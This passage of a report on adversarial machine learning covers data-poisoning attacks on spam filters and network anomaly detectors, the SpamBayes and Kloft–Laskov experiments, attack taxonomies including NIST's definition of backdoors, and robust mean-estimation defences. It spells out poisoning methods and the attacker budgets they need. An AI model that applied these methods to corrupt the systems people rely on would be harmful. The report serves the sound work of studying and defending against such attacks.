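Bshouty and colleagues showed that if an opponent can choose which examples to replace, and replaces a fraction ε of them, no learner can guarantee an error below 2ε. Suppose ε is 0.10 and invoices make up 20% of the mail, so 1,000 messages include 200 invoices, all correctly labeled. The opponent replaces 100 of these with invoices that have the opposite label. The learner now sees 100 invoices with each label and may misclassify every invoice, which is a fifth of all mail. Under the weaker malicious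 model, the opponent would overwrite 100 random messages, most of them not invoices. About 180 correctly labeled invoices would remain, outnumbering the 100 false ones.

Each replacement by the nasty opponent counts twice, once for the honest vote it removes and once for the false vote it adds. The attacker who overwrote the income of 80 gained from the same effect. With unlimited data and ε = 0.10, the smallest errors that a learner can guarantee are:

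| Corruption | Fixed predictions | Randomised predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Random label flips | 0% | 0% |
| Malicious noise | 11.1% | 5.6% |
| Nasty noise | 20% | 15% |

The 15% figure also comes from Blanc. It falls to 10% if the learner has a large enough sample of unlabelled mail that the attacker has not touched. Protecting some data from the attacker can therefore help even if the data are unlabelled.

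*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) connects both models to data poisoning, the corruption of training data so that the trained model serves the attacker. But the opponent in these models wants only a high error rate, regardless of which messages the filter gets wrong, while a spammer may want one particular advertisement to get through.

### A taxonomy of attacks

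Barreno and colleagues sorted attacks on learning systems along three axes, in a preliminary version in 2006 and in full in 2010.

Influence describes the attacker's capability. The attacker alters the training data in a causative attack, but in an exploratory attack only looks for inputs that the trained classifier gets wrong.

Security violation and specificity describe the attacker's goal. An integrity attack gets harmful inputs past the classifier, and an availability attack makes it block harmless ones. Either kind of attack can target one particular input or be indiscriminate. The three axes give eight classes, although specificity is a matter of degree.

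In a causative integrity attack, a spammer might plan to advertise with the line "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The spammer first sends out harmless mail containing "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both lines contain the same words, so a filter that uses only which words occur treats them as identical. If it trains on the harmless version as legitimate mail, it will let the advertisement through. In an exploratory integrity attack, the spammer disguises spam-like words or adds harmless ones until a message passes the filter.

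In a causative availability attack, the attacker puts ordinary words into spam so that the filter learns to treat them as signs of spam. Exploratory availability attacks on the learning component are uncommon. Barreno and colleagues suspect that an attacker who wants to disrupt a service but can't influence training usually has easier ways to do it.

Researchers had already demonstrated causative attacks on systems that learn to recognise malicious network traffic. In the "red herring" attack, the attacker puts an irrelevant feature in all the malicious samples used for training. The detector learns to treat the feature as a necessary part of the malicious code, and the attacker then drops it. In the "allergy" attack, a machine behaves as if it were infected, then sends traffic that resembles legitimate requests to some service, so the defence system learns to block those requests.

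The axes also define a game. The defender first chooses a learning procedure. The attacker, who may know that choice, then chooses how to influence the later inputs and, in a causative attack, the training data as well. After training, the system classifies the later inputs, and each decision incurs a loss.

Influence therefore determines which moves the attacker has and when they take effect, and the goal determines the cost function. In an integrity attack, the cost is high for harmful inputs that get through, and in an availability attack, it is high for harmless inputs that the system blocks. A targeted attack concentrates the cost on a few inputs, while an indiscriminate one spreads it widely. For simplicity, Barreno and colleagues mostly assume that what harms the defender benefits the attacker, as in Huber's game between Nature and the Statistician.

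In the causative game as written, the attacker fixes the distribution of the training data before the sample is drawn, but chooses the later inputs after seeing both the sample and the trained classifier. In this report's terms, the attacker is oblivious during training and adaptive afterwards. An attacker who reads the training set first, like the nasty opponent, would need a different order of moves.

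A defence can fail if it assumes the wrong order of moves between attacker and defender. Barreno and colleagues discuss a 2004 spam classifier by Dalvi and co-workers, designed for spammers who disguise their messages in the best way to fool an ordinary filter. It works if spammers do this, but if they leave their messages unchanged, it makes mistakes that the ordinary filter would have avoided. The game also excludes spammers who respond to the new classifier.

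### Ten emails against a spam filter

Barreno and colleagues tested causative availability attacks on SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter. SpamBayes gives each word a score, roughly the probability that a message containing it is spam. It combines the scores of a message's words, treating the words as independent, and labels the message legitimate, spam or unsure.

The attacker can put any text in an email but has little control over its headers, and every attack email enters the training data labeled "spam". The attacker might want the filter to block legitimate mail so that the user stops using the filter and sees the advertisements, or so that a competitor loses orders.

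In a dictionary attack, which is indiscriminate, each attack email contains a huge list of words. In a focused attack, which is targeted, the attacker expects a particular legitimate message and fills the attack emails with whatever words from it they can guess. The test inboxes came from a public collection of 92,189 emails, based on mail from the energy company Enron. Each held about 1,000 training messages, half of them spam. The attacker controlled 1% of the training data, or about ten emails.

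| What the attacker knows | Accepted as legitimate | Unsure | Blocked as spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97% | 2.5% | 0% |
| An English dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% |
| 90,000 common words from Usenet forums | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Every word that could occur | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |
| 10% of the target's words | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| 30% of the target's words | 30% | 65% | 5.2% |
| 50% of the target's words | 5.8% | 71% | 23% |
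| All of the target's words | 0% | 14% | 86% |

The dictionary rows cover legitimate mail in general, while the last four rows cover only the target messages, averaged over 35 attacks. The Usenet list does more damage than the dictionary because it includes the slang and misspellings that people use in emails. A real attacker can only approximate the ideal of including every possible word.

One per cent of the data has such a large effect because most words are rare, so the attack emails can supply most of the evidence about them. For example, a word might occur in one legitimate message and no spam. After ten attack emails containing it, ten of the eleven messages with that word are spam, and its score rises from near 0 to about 0.91 (ignoring the smoothing that SpamBayes applies). The same ten emails raise the score of a common word, found in 200 legitimate messages and 100 spam messages,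 only from 0.33 to 0.35.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), which shares its name with the later NIST taxonomy, explains the rest of the effect. An email can do little more with any one word than include it or leave it out, but it can include tens of thousands of words at once. The next legitimate message is unlikely to contain any particular rare word, but it will probably contain several rare words.

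### A defence that depends on the attacker's goal

Barreno and colleagues propose a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). It trains the filter with and without a candidate message and compares the two versions' accuracy on a quiz set of messages with known labels. If the candidate lowers accuracy by much more than ordinary messages do, RONI discards it.

RONI removed every dictionary attack email and restored the share of legitimate mail accepted to 95%. It mostly failed against focused attacks, removing 7% of the attack emails when the attacker guessed a tenth of the target's words and 25% when the attacker guessed them all. In the latter case, the filter still blocked 66% of the targets and accepted only 21%. A dictionary attack damages all kinds of mail, so the damage shows up in the quiz set, whereas a focused attack damages one future message that may resemble nothing in the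 quiz set. The attacker has the same budget and access to training data in both attacks, so whether the defence works depends on the attacker's goal.

RONI has drawbacks even when nobody attacks. It discarded about 3% of ordinary messages, and the filter then accepted 95% of legitimate mail, down from 97%. But it caught 87% of spam, up from 80%, apparently because training on some ordinary messages makes the filter less accurate. Training took about a hundred times as long. RONI may also reject the first examples of a new kind of spam, because they look unlike earlier spam.

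Other attackers are limited in ways that ε doesn't measure. Huang and colleagues distinguish an insertion model, in which the attacker has unlimited control over a few data points, from an alteration model, in which the attacker can change many or all of them, but only to a limited degree. They applied the alteration model to a detector that monitors traffic volumes on a computer network. The attacker can add traffic but cannot delete or falsify what others send. Before flooding a target with traffic, the attacker adds extra traffic along the same route so that the detector learns to treat large variations there as normal. An attacker who saw only the link where the extra traffic entered increased the share of missed attacks from 3.67% to 28% by raising average traffic by 10%.

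The median offers no protection against an attacker who can alter every record. If the attacker raises each of the ten incomes by 5, the mean and the median both rise by 5. A high breakdown point helps when most records are intact, but this attacker has changed them all.

### Overestimating the attacker

Barreno and colleagues prefer to overestimate the attacker, which agrees with Kerckhoffs' principle that security must not depend on keeping the method secret. For SpamBayes, it is realistic to assume that the attacker knows the algorithm, since anyone can download the source code.

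Huang and colleagues accept the principle but warn that a threat model may be "overly pessimistic" if it assumes the attacker has unrealistic knowledge. They say designers should assume that the algorithm is public. Designers can sometimes keep the features secret, although many features are standard and easy to guess. Assuming that the attacker does not know the data is often more reasonable, because many systems already protect their data for other reasons.

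An overly pessimistic threat model can lead to a defence that wastes accuracy or computing time. Barreno and colleagues note that protecting a learner against the worst case generally makes it less effective on average. An analyst who switches from the mean to the median gets 57% more variance on clean Gaussian data, and no benefit if nobody could have tampered with the records. RONI's extra computing time is also wasted on an inbox that nobody attacks.

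The SpamBayes results support both positions. An attacker who knows only the victim's language can keep a third of legitimate mail from being accepted, so hiding the inbox would not protect the filter. But knowledge matters a great deal in the focused attack. An attacker who knows a tenth of the target's words gets no targets blocked outright, while one who knows all of them gets 86% blocked. A designer who assumed the attacker had complete knowledge would greatly overestimate the danger from a stranger, though perhaps not from a colleague who has seen earlier drafts of the message. It seems sensible to treat the algorithm as public and measure the damage at several levels of knowledge about the data, as these experiments do.

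### What NIST kept and added

The 2025 NIST taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, keeps the distinction between attacks on training and attacks on a finished model, and calls the main kinds poisoning and evasion. It also keeps integrity and availability as goals and, like Huang and colleagues in 2011, adds privacy, where the attacker wants to extract information about the training data or the model. For generative AI, it adds misuse, where the attacker gets around developers' restrictions on harmful uses.

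Some terms have changed meaning. For Barreno and colleagues, availability attacks usually work through false positives. Vassilev and colleagues define them as attacks that disrupt other users' timely and reliable access to a service, including those that only make a model slow or expensive to run. They class targeted poisoning as an integrity attack because the attacker forces the model to give a chosen wrong answer. The focused attack on SpamBayes, classed as a targeted availability attack in 2010, would therefore be an integrity attack under the 2025 definitions. Anyone comparing defences across the two periods has to check which definition a claim is based on.

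The taxonomy for predictive systems replaces the single influence axis with a list of six capabilities. An attacker may control the training data, the test data, the model's parameters or the source code, or may be able to query the model. The sixth entry, label limit, is a restriction for attackers who cannot choose the labels of their poisoned examples. The longer list makes it possible to describe a backdoor, which is behaviour that an attacker plants by poisoning and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The attacker has to put the trigger into the training data and later into an input, so a backdoor attack usually needs control of both training and test data. In the 2010 game, a causative attacker could already act at both stages, but the earlier taxonomy had no separate class for attacks that have to do so.

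The attacker's knowledge becomes a separate dimension of the threat model, with gray-box attacks between white-box and black-box ones. A gray-box attacker might know a model's architecture but not its parameters, or have data similar to the training set but not the set itself.

The six capabilities specify kinds of access but not amounts. Control of training data means control of "a subset", which could be ten emails or half the inbox. Kearns and Li's limit does specify an amount, and together with the matching learner it covers every opponent within that budget. Vassilev and colleagues point out that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no security proofs of the kind found in parts of cryptography. Developers adopt many defences because they appear to work in practice, and a new attack may defeat them.

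## 2006 to 2012: How far a poisoned average moves

The attackers described so far corrupt a sample once, before the analyst computes an estimate from it. Many security systems keep learning while they run, so an attacker can corrupt a little data, wait for the system to adjust, and use the adjustment to corrupt more. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) worked out how far an attacker can move the running average that a detector compares network traffic with, then checked the answer on real web traffic.

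The problem arose when researchers were designing detectors for email viruses and network intrusions, according to *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019). Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph, then at Berkeley, published a first analysis in 2006.

### A range check that moves

The detector represents each piece of traffic as a point, and its initial centre c₀ is the average of n harmless points. It accepts a new point within distance r of the current centre and otherwise raises an alarm. Normal traffic changes with the time of day and with the software people use, so the detector updates its centre after every point it accepts, leaving out the points it rejects. The radius r stays fixed, partly because a detector that also learned its radius would give attackers a second thing to poison.

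For single numbers, this is a range check whose limits move with the mean. Suppose an office holds 1,000 income records with a mean of 40, and accepts a new record only if its income is within 40 of the current mean. At first it accepts incomes from 0 to 80. If false records raise the mean to 50, it accepts incomes from 10 to 90.

The attacker wants one particular point A, initially outside the ball, to be accepted. In the previous section's taxonomy, this is a targeted causative integrity attack. For a network, A would be a request that breaks into a server. For the office, we take A to be an income of 200.

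The attacker can add points to the training data but cannot edit or delete existing ones. Kloft and Laskov compare this to having "append" permission without "write" permission. A stranger who can send requests to a server is normally in this position.

The attacker also knows the algorithm and the exact position of the centre throughout the attack. Kloft and Laskov justify the assumption about the algorithm by Kerckhoffs' principle. Knowing the centre is plausible here because anyone who can listen to the traffic reaching the server can compute nearly the same average.

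Their analysis has four steps, which they also recommend for other learning algorithms. They formalise the learner and the attacker, state the attacker's constraints, find the best attack within those constraints, and bound how much the attacker can gain from it. They want a proof because an experiment covers only the attacks someone tried.

### The best place for a false point

Let a be the direction from the original centre to A, as a vector of length 1. The relative displacement after i steps is

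Dᵢ = (cᵢ − c₀)·a / r,

where cᵢ is the centre at that time. It measures how far the centre has moved towards A, in radii, and ignores any sideways movement. An income of 200 is 160 above the original mean, or four radii. The office will accept it once the mean is within one radius of it, so the attacker needs D = 3, which means a mean of 160.

Any point the detector accepts can be written as c + b, where c is the current centre and b has length at most r. If the new point has weight 1/m in the average, the centre moves by b/m and D grows by (b·a)/(mr). Since b has length at most r, this growth is at most 1/m, and it equals 1/m only if b = ra. The best false point therefore lies on the edge of the ball, in A's direction. A point further out in that direction would move the centre more if accepted, but the detector would reject it.

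In the office, the first false record should read 80. If it replaces a record at the mean, the mean rises by 0.04, and the next false record can read 80.04. Taking the largest possible step each time is also the best plan for the whole attack, because the gain from a step does not depend on where the centre is.

### What the detector forgets

Suppose the detector keeps all its data. The first false point then has weight 1/(n+1), the second has weight 1/(n+2), and so on, so

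Dᵢ = 1/(n+1) + 1/(n+2) + … + 1/(n+i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

The inequality holds because each term 1/(n+k) is smaller than the area under the curve 1/x between n+k−1 and n+k. Solving for i gives i ≥ n(e^D − 1). To reach D = 3, the attacker needs about 19n false points, or 19,000 in the office. To reach D = 5, they need about 147n.

This exponential growth in the number of false points is Nelson and Joseph's result, and Kloft and Laskov give a new proof of it. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) describes a variant in which the detector retrains only between rounds and the attacker can send many points per round. In the simplest case there is no honest data, so a single false point moves the centre a full radius. An attacker who sends one point per round reaches D = 3 with 11 points in 11 rounds. Reaching it in four rounds takes 27 points, sent in batches of 1,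 2, 6 and 18. Large early batches are wasteful because every false point adds to the weight that later ones have to move.

Keeping all the data makes the detector hard to poison, but it also makes it slow to follow honest changes, which was the reason for updating it. Kloft and Laskov therefore studied detectors with a fixed window of n points, where each new point replaces an old one. In the simplest version, the detector removes a copy of the current centre. Each false point then has weight 1/n however long the attack has lasted, and

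Dᵢ = i/n.

The attacker now needs 3n points to reach D = 3, which in the office is 3,000 points instead of 19,000. If the detector discards a random stored point, the result is the same on average.

Kloft and Laskov say that discarding the oldest point can be handled similarly, but the attacker does better under this rule. The first n points discarded are all honest ones from around the original centre, and removing them moves the mean further than removing copies of the current centre would. After n false points, D is about 1.7 instead of 1.

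They also tried discarding the stored point nearest to the new one. A false point then replaces a neighbour and moves the mean only in proportion to the gap between the two. In simulations with 100 stored points, D still grew in proportion to the number of false points. When the data had few dimensions, the attack was about as slow as against a detector that keeps every point, but with 100 dimensions it was faster than i/n. A rough explanation is that stored points lie farther apart in more dimensions. If they fill the ball evenly, the typical gap is about n^(−1/d) radii in d dimensions. With 100 points, that is 0.1 radii in two dimensions but 0.95 in a hundred.

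### An attacker who controls a share of the traffic

All these attackers eventually succeed, because no honest data arrive during the attack. Suppose instead that each new point comes from the attacker with probability ε and otherwise from the honest distribution, whose mean is still c₀. Assume for now that the detector accepts every honest point, even one outside the moved ball.

A false point moves the centre forward by 1/n radii. An honest point lies at the original centre on average, so it moves the centre back by D/n. The expected change per point is

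[ε − (1−ε)D]/n.

The centre advances as long as this is positive and stops when the two forces balance:

(1−ε)D = ε, and therefore D = ε/(1−ε).

The expected displacement approaches this ceiling from below and never exceeds it, however long the attack lasts. After t points, honest and false together, it is

E(D) = (1 − (1 − (1−ε)/n)^t) · ε/(1−ε).

With ε = 0.05, the centre covers about 61% of the distance to the ceiling in one window length and 99% in five. Kloft and Laskov simulated this case with a window of 100,000 and found that the centre followed the formula closely.

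In the office, an attacker with a tenth of the records can raise the mean from 40 to 44.4. The fixed range check in the first section would have stopped them at εr, which is a rise of 4. The additional 0.4 comes from the moving limits. False records of 80 raise the mean by 4, so the office now accepts 84. False records of 84 raise it by 4.4, so it accepts 84.4, and so on. In radii, the total is

ε + ε² + ε³ + … = ε/(1−ε).

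The formula ε‖v‖ for the shifted mean still holds, but the false points now lie 1 + D radii from the truth instead of one. This barely changes the shift when ε is small (0.053 radii instead of 0.05 at ε = 0.05) but doubles it at ε = 0.5. The Kearns–Li limit on a classifier's error, also ε/(1−ε), comes from a balance of the same form.

Solving for the budget gives ε = D/(1+D). For an office with 1,000 records, the three results compare as follows:

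| Displacement needed | False records, all data kept | False records, fixed window | Share needed if honest records keep arriving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 | 15% |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 | 75% |
| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 | 83% |

A long memory helps a lot against distant targets but hardly helps against near ones, because ln(1 + i/n) is close to i/n when i is much smaller than n. It also doesn't change the ceiling of ε/(1−ε), because the balance above does not involve n. A detector that keeps all its data would drift towards the same ceiling, but more and more slowly.

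### Counting false alarms

The assumption that the detector accepts every honest point favours the defender. When the mean income has risen to 44.4, the office rejects honest incomes below 4.4, which would have pulled the mean down most. As the ball moves further, it excludes more honest points, so the attacker can move it faster.

Kloft and Laskov therefore add a second constraint. The operator monitors the share of honest points that the detector rejects, and if it exceeds a limit α, the system goes back to a safe earlier state. In their model the attack has then failed. If the honest data are also symmetric around the centre along the attack direction, the expected displacement satisfies

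D ≤ (ε + α(1−ε)) / ((1−ε)(1−α)).

The limit α enters this bound twice. Up to a share α of the honest points no longer pull the centre back, and the honest points that remain can average up to α radii in the attacker's direction. The bound is easier to read after adding 1 to both sides:

1 + D ≤ 1 / ((1−ε)(1−α)).

False alarms and false data therefore have the same effect on the bound. With ε = 0.05, increasing α from 0 to 0.005 raises the bound only from 0.053 to 0.058.

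If the operator sets α too low, ordinary fluctuations keep switching the updates off, and if it is too high, an attack can get past the defense. In tests on web traffic, Kloft and Laskov found 0.5% reasonable. They suggest collecting traffic for a period such as 24 hours and estimating the false-alarm rate before training on that traffic.

Whether this protection works depends on the attacker's goal, as it did with RONI and the spam filter. An attacker who wants the detector to stop learning, so that it gradually goes out of date, could push the centre just far enough to trigger the reset. This would be a failed attack by the model's definition, even though it achieved the attacker's goal.

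### Twenty exploits and real web traffic

For the experiments, Kloft and Laskov recorded ten days of web requests at Fraunhofer FIRST, a German research institute. They drew 2,950 of the 145,069 requests at random as harmless data. For malicious data, they used 69 attacks from Metasploit, a toolkit for testing the security of computer systems. The attacks came from 20 classes of exploit. An exploit is input that makes a vulnerable program run the attacker's code. They represented each request as a vector of the three-byte sequences in it and scaled the vectors to the same length.

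In the first experiment, the attacker controlled all new traffic. The detector stored 250 requests and replaced the one nearest to each new arrival. Replacing between 2% and 35% of the stored requests was enough to get each exploit accepted. The centre moved about half as fast as i/n. Kloft and Laskov attribute this to the approximations they needed to build the attack, since each false point must correspond to an actual request, not just a convenient position in space.

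They next calculated how much of the traffic an attacker would need if honest requests kept arriving. They centred the detector on 1,000 harmless requests and set the radius so that it would reject 0.1% of harmless traffic. They then measured how far each class of exploit lay outside the ball and converted the distance into a critical share with ε = D/(1+D). Some of the results were:

| Exploit | Distance outside the ball, in radii | Critical share of traffic |
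|---|---|---|
| ALT-N WebAdmin | 0.058 | 5.5% |
| AWStats | 0.067 | 6.3% |
| PHP Include | 0.097 | 8.8% |
| HTTP tunnel | 0.160 | 13.8% |
| IIS 5.0 WebDAV | 0.179 | 15.2% |

These rows include the lowest and highest of the 20 values. Five exploits needed less than 10% of the traffic, and the other fifteen needed between 13% and 15.2%. An attacker who doesn't mind which exploit succeeds would choose the one that needs the least traffic among those that work on the server, so the highest values matter only to an attacker with no alternative.

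Kloft and Laskov expect such shares to be impractical to reach on highly visible sites, but this is less convincing for small ones. At the critical share, the attacker sends D false requests for each honest one. The institute recorded about 14,500 requests a day, so the WebDAV attacker would need about 2,600 false requests a day and the ALT-N attacker about 840, numbers that one computer could easily send.

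Finally, they simulated the poisoning attack itself for the nearest and the farthest exploit. For WebDAV, the predicted threshold was ε = 0.152, and the attack failed at 0.14 and succeeded at 0.16. For ALT-N, the predicted threshold was 0.055, and the attack failed at 0.045 and succeeded at 0.06.

The WebDAV result also shows the effect of the moving limits. Against a fixed range check, an attacker would need ε = 0.179 to move the centre by 0.179 radii, so 0.16 would not have been enough. (Allowing for a false-alarm rate of 0.5% lowers the predicted threshold from 0.152 to about 0.148, which fits the two tests equally well.)

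### Luck, drift and quiet hours

Kloft and Laskov write that below the critical share an attack fails even with infinite effort, which is true of the expected displacement, but the attacker needs the detector to accept A only once. False and honest points arrive in random order, so the centre fluctuates around its expected position. With a window of 1,000 and ε = 0.14, the recursion above gives these fluctuations a standard deviation of about 0.01 radii. The WebDAV exploit needs a displacement of 0.179, less than two standard deviations above the expected ceiling of 0.163, so chance fluctuations would probably let a patient attacker succeed eventually.

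At ε = 0.05, the gap is more than twenty standard deviations, so luck is not a practical concern. A longer window also reduces the variance, which makes the threshold sharper but doesn't change the ceiling. An operator who relies on the formula should leave a margin below the critical share, and a wider one if the window is short.

The analysis also assumes that the mean of honest traffic stays fixed, although the detector uses a finite window because traffic changes. If honest traffic shifts towards A, the attacker doesn't have to move the mean as far. For example, if the mean shifts 0.1 radii in that direction, the WebDAV attacker needs to move it only another 0.079 radii, and the critical share falls from 15.2% to 7.3%. A shift away from A helps the defender, but an attacker who can watch the traffic can wait for a shift towards A.

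The attacker's share may not be constant either. Someone who sends false requests at a steady rate and makes up 5% of the traffic by day will make up about 34% at night if honest traffic falls to a tenth. That raises the ceiling from 0.053 to 0.53. Whether the centre can reach the higher ceiling before morning depends on how quickly the window turns over. At the institute's average rate, a window of 1,000 requests covers less than two hours, but it would cover a much longer period on a quiet night. A limit on the attacker's average share over a day is therefore not enough to justify the bound.

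The theorems cover only this kind of detector. Slow poisoning also works against other detectors, but without an equally simple limit on its effect. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, tested "Boiling Frog" attacks on a traffic-volume detector like the one in the previous section. The attacker increased the added traffic by a constant percentage every week. Increases of 5% or 15% a week made the detector miss many more attacks within a few weeks. Increases of 1% or 2% took many weeks to do the same, but were harder to notice.

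Kloft and Laskov's proofs extend to detectors that first map the data into another space, where a simple ball can stand for a complicated region of the original data. The best false point in that space may not correspond to any request that an attacker could send, so the bounds remain valid but may overestimate what an attacker can do. Kloft and Laskov consider this acceptable in a security analysis. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) gives a method for constructing poisoned examples directly in the original data for the support vector machine, a widely used type of classifier.

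Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) later bounded the attacker's gain, the fourth step, for a broad family of attacks on classifiers that remove outliers before training. Their bounds are approximate and rely partly on the assumption that the data set is large enough for training error to match error on new data.

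## 2016 to 2020: Shifting the mean in many dimensions

Kloft and Laskov's attacker could add points to the data but could not change anyone else's. A stronger attacker can also overwrite honest points, and any attacker does more damage when each record holds hundreds of numbers instead of one. For decades, no fast method gave good protection in that setting, until two groups of computer scientists found the first ones in 2016.

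Most of this work assumes strong contamination, as defined in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019). The attacker inspects all n samples drawn from the honest distribution and replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary points. The analyst receives the resulting n points without knowing which are false. The attacker also knows the analyst's method and has unlimited computing power. This is the nasty noise model of Bshouty and colleagues, without the labels.

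### Adding, deleting and replacing

An attacker who replaces a point deletes an honest point and adds a false one. *Introduction to Robust Statistics* also covers attackers who can only delete or only add points. Suppose the honest data are Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the sample is large, and ε = 0.10.

An attacker who can only add points moves the median by at most 0.140, as in Huber's model. An attacker who can only delete does best to remove the lowest tenth of the honest values. Half of the remaining values then lie above the new median b, so 1 − Φ(b) = (1−ε)/2, and b is 0.126. An attacker who can replace points moves the lowest tenth to the far right. The share of the data above b is then 1 − Φ(b) + ε, which must equal one half, so

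b = Φ⁻¹(1/2 + ε) = 0.253.

| The attacker can | Worst shift of the median | Worst shift of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a tenth of the data | 0.126 | 0.195 |
| Add points until a tenth are false | 0.140 | unlimited |
| Replace a tenth of the data | 0.253 | unlimited |

Deleting is the weakest ability because it moves the mean far only if the honest data already contain an extreme value.

No estimator has a smaller worst shift than the median in any of the three cases. The example of the two towns showed this for an attacker who adds points, and a similar argument covers attackers who delete or replace them. Suppose two bell curves have centres 2b apart and the total variation distance between them is δ. An attacker who deletes points can reduce either curve to the area under both by removing a share δ. An attacker who replaces points can turn either curve into the average of the two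 by moving a share δ/2. In both cases the analyst sees the same data whichever curve the honest data came from, so any estimate misses one of the centres by at least b. For these curves δ = 2Φ(b) − 1, and setting each attacker's share equal to ε gives the median's shifts in the table.

For small ε, the worst shift is about 1.25ε for an attacker who adds or deletes and 2.5ε for one who replaces.

### Why longer records help the attacker

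Now let each record hold d independent numbers, each with standard deviation 1. A record's squared distance from the mean is a sum of d squares, each equal to 1 on average, so the distance is about √d. With d = 100, about 95% of honest records lie between 8.6 and 11.4 from the mean, and practically none lie close to it.

A check on distance therefore has to accept records √d away from the mean, which is 10 for d = 100. An attacker can put a tenth of the data at that distance, all in the same direction, and every false record will pass. The mean then moves by ε‖v‖ = ε√d, which is 1.0 for d = 100 and 10 for d = 10,000.

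Taking the median of each number separately does not help. Suppose every false record has the value 1 in all 100 places, which again puts it at distance √100 = 10. In each place a tenth of the values are false and lie above the median, so each median moves by 0.140. The combined shift has length 0.140 × √100 = 1.40, more than the 1.0 by which the same records move the mean.

The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, does little better. Each record in effect pulls on the estimate with the same force, however far away it is. When the estimate is a distance s from the honest centre, the honest pulls mostly cancel, leaving an average of about s/√d per record. The false records all pull the same way. The forces balance when (1−ε)s/√d = ε, which gives s ≈ 1.1 in the example. Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016) proved in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* that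 this estimator's error grows polynomially with the dimension.

Tukey had proposed a median in 1975 that avoids the problem. To find a point's depth, we take every flat cut through the point, count the share of the data on each side, and keep the smallest share. The Tukey median is the point with the greatest depth. It is close to the ordinary median of the data in every direction, and for Gaussian data its error is of order ε whatever the dimension. (An error "of order ε" is at most a constant times ε, leaving aside the sampling error that more data would remove.)

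However, computing the Tukey median is NP-hard, so probably no method can compute it quickly for every data set. *Introduction to Robust Statistics* describes a simpler estimator with the same guarantee, which takes ordinary medians in a finite set of directions. But the number of directions grows exponentially with d. If it doubled with every dimension, 100 dimensions would need about 10³⁰ directions. Huber wrote that such estimators "break down by failing to give a timely answer".

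According to *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2025), every method before 2016 had either a running time that grew exponentially with the dimension or an error that grew polynomially with it.

### A shift shows up in the variance

False points can move the mean far only if many of them lie on the same side, and that stretches the data in that direction. Suppose that the honest points have variance 1 along the direction of the attack and that the false points all lie at distance v. The mean moves by Δ = εv, and the variance of the corrupted data in that direction is

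(1−ε) + ε(1−ε)v² = (1−ε) + (1−ε)Δ²/ε.

The second term is the variance the attack adds. With ε = 0.10, a shift of 1 adds 9, which is easy to notice when the variance should be 1. A shift of √ε, or about 0.32, adds only 0.9. An analyst who knows only that the honest variance is at most 1 may miss this, because the honest points might hardly vary in this direction, leaving the total within the limit. If the analyst knew that the honest variance equals 1, a total of 1.8 would be suspicious.

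The analyst therefore doesn't have to identify every false point. False points at ordinary distances in random directions may be impossible to tell from honest ones, but they mostly cancel out, so they do little harm. Diakonikolas and Kane call the false points that matter "consequential outliers".

The covariance matrix, a table of each number's variance and each pair's covariance, determines the variance in every direction. Standard linear algebra can use it to find the direction of largest variance quickly, without checking as many directions as the Tukey median requires.

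### The filter, step by step

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, turned this observation into an algorithm called a filter. For Gaussian data with variance 1 in every direction, it works as follows:

1. Discard any points that are obviously too far from the rest.
2. Compute the mean and covariance matrix of the remaining points.
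3. Find the direction in which the variance is largest.
4. If that variance exceeds 1 by no more than a constant times ε log(1/ε), stop and report the mean.
5. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the mean in that direction. Find a threshold beyond which there are many more points than a Gaussian would produce, delete those points, and go back to step 2.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 records of 100 numbers each, and 1,000 of them are false and lie at distance 10 from the true mean in a single direction. The mean is off by 1, and the largest variance is about 9.9. Along that direction, the false records are at +9 from the shifted mean and the honest ones are spread around −1. Hardly any honest record is more than 5 from the shifted mean, so the filter can delete everything beyond 5 and lose almost no honest records. On the next round, the largest variance is close to 1 and the filter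 stops. The mean of the remaining 9,000 records differs from the true mean by about 0.1, which is the ordinary sampling error for that many records of this length.

With a subtler attack, the filter also deletes some honest points, but the proof limits how many. A suitable threshold always exists when the variance is too large. The honest points cannot account for the excess, so the false points must, and a small share of the data can add that much variance only by being further from the mean than Gaussian tails allow. Diakonikolas and Kane show that the threshold can be chosen so that at least two thirds of the deleted points are false. Over all rounds, the filter then deletes at most half as many honest points as false ones.

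Second, losing a few honest points does limited harm. An attacker who deletes the most damaging tenth of a Gaussian sample moves its mean by only 0.195 standard deviations. Diakonikolas and Kane call a sample stable if every subset containing a fraction 1−ε of its points has nearly the right mean and nearly the right variance in every direction. A Gaussian sample is stable with high probability once its size is a large enough multiple of d/ε².

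The filter's accuracy also follows from these facts. Removing the tails of a Gaussian sample changes its variance by up to order ε log(1/ε), so the filter has to tolerate excess variance of that size. Shifting the mean by Δ adds about Δ²/ε to the variance. Setting the two equal gives an error of order ε√log(1/ε), which does not depend on the dimension.

If the analyst knows only an upper limit on the variance, they have no Gaussian tail to compare the data with. They can instead use a randomised filter, which deletes each of the most extreme points with a probability proportional to its squared distance from the mean along the suspicious direction. On average, the filter deletes at least as many false points as honest ones. Diakonikolas and Kane report that on real data with planted outliers, the filter typically finishes within a few rounds.

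Lai and colleagues independently found a different method in the same year. They considered an attacker who uses decoys. A few false points at both ends of one axis create a large variance without moving the mean, while the other false points move it along a second axis with a smaller variance. The direction of largest variance then gives no clue to the shift. (The filter deals with decoys by deleting them and looking again.)

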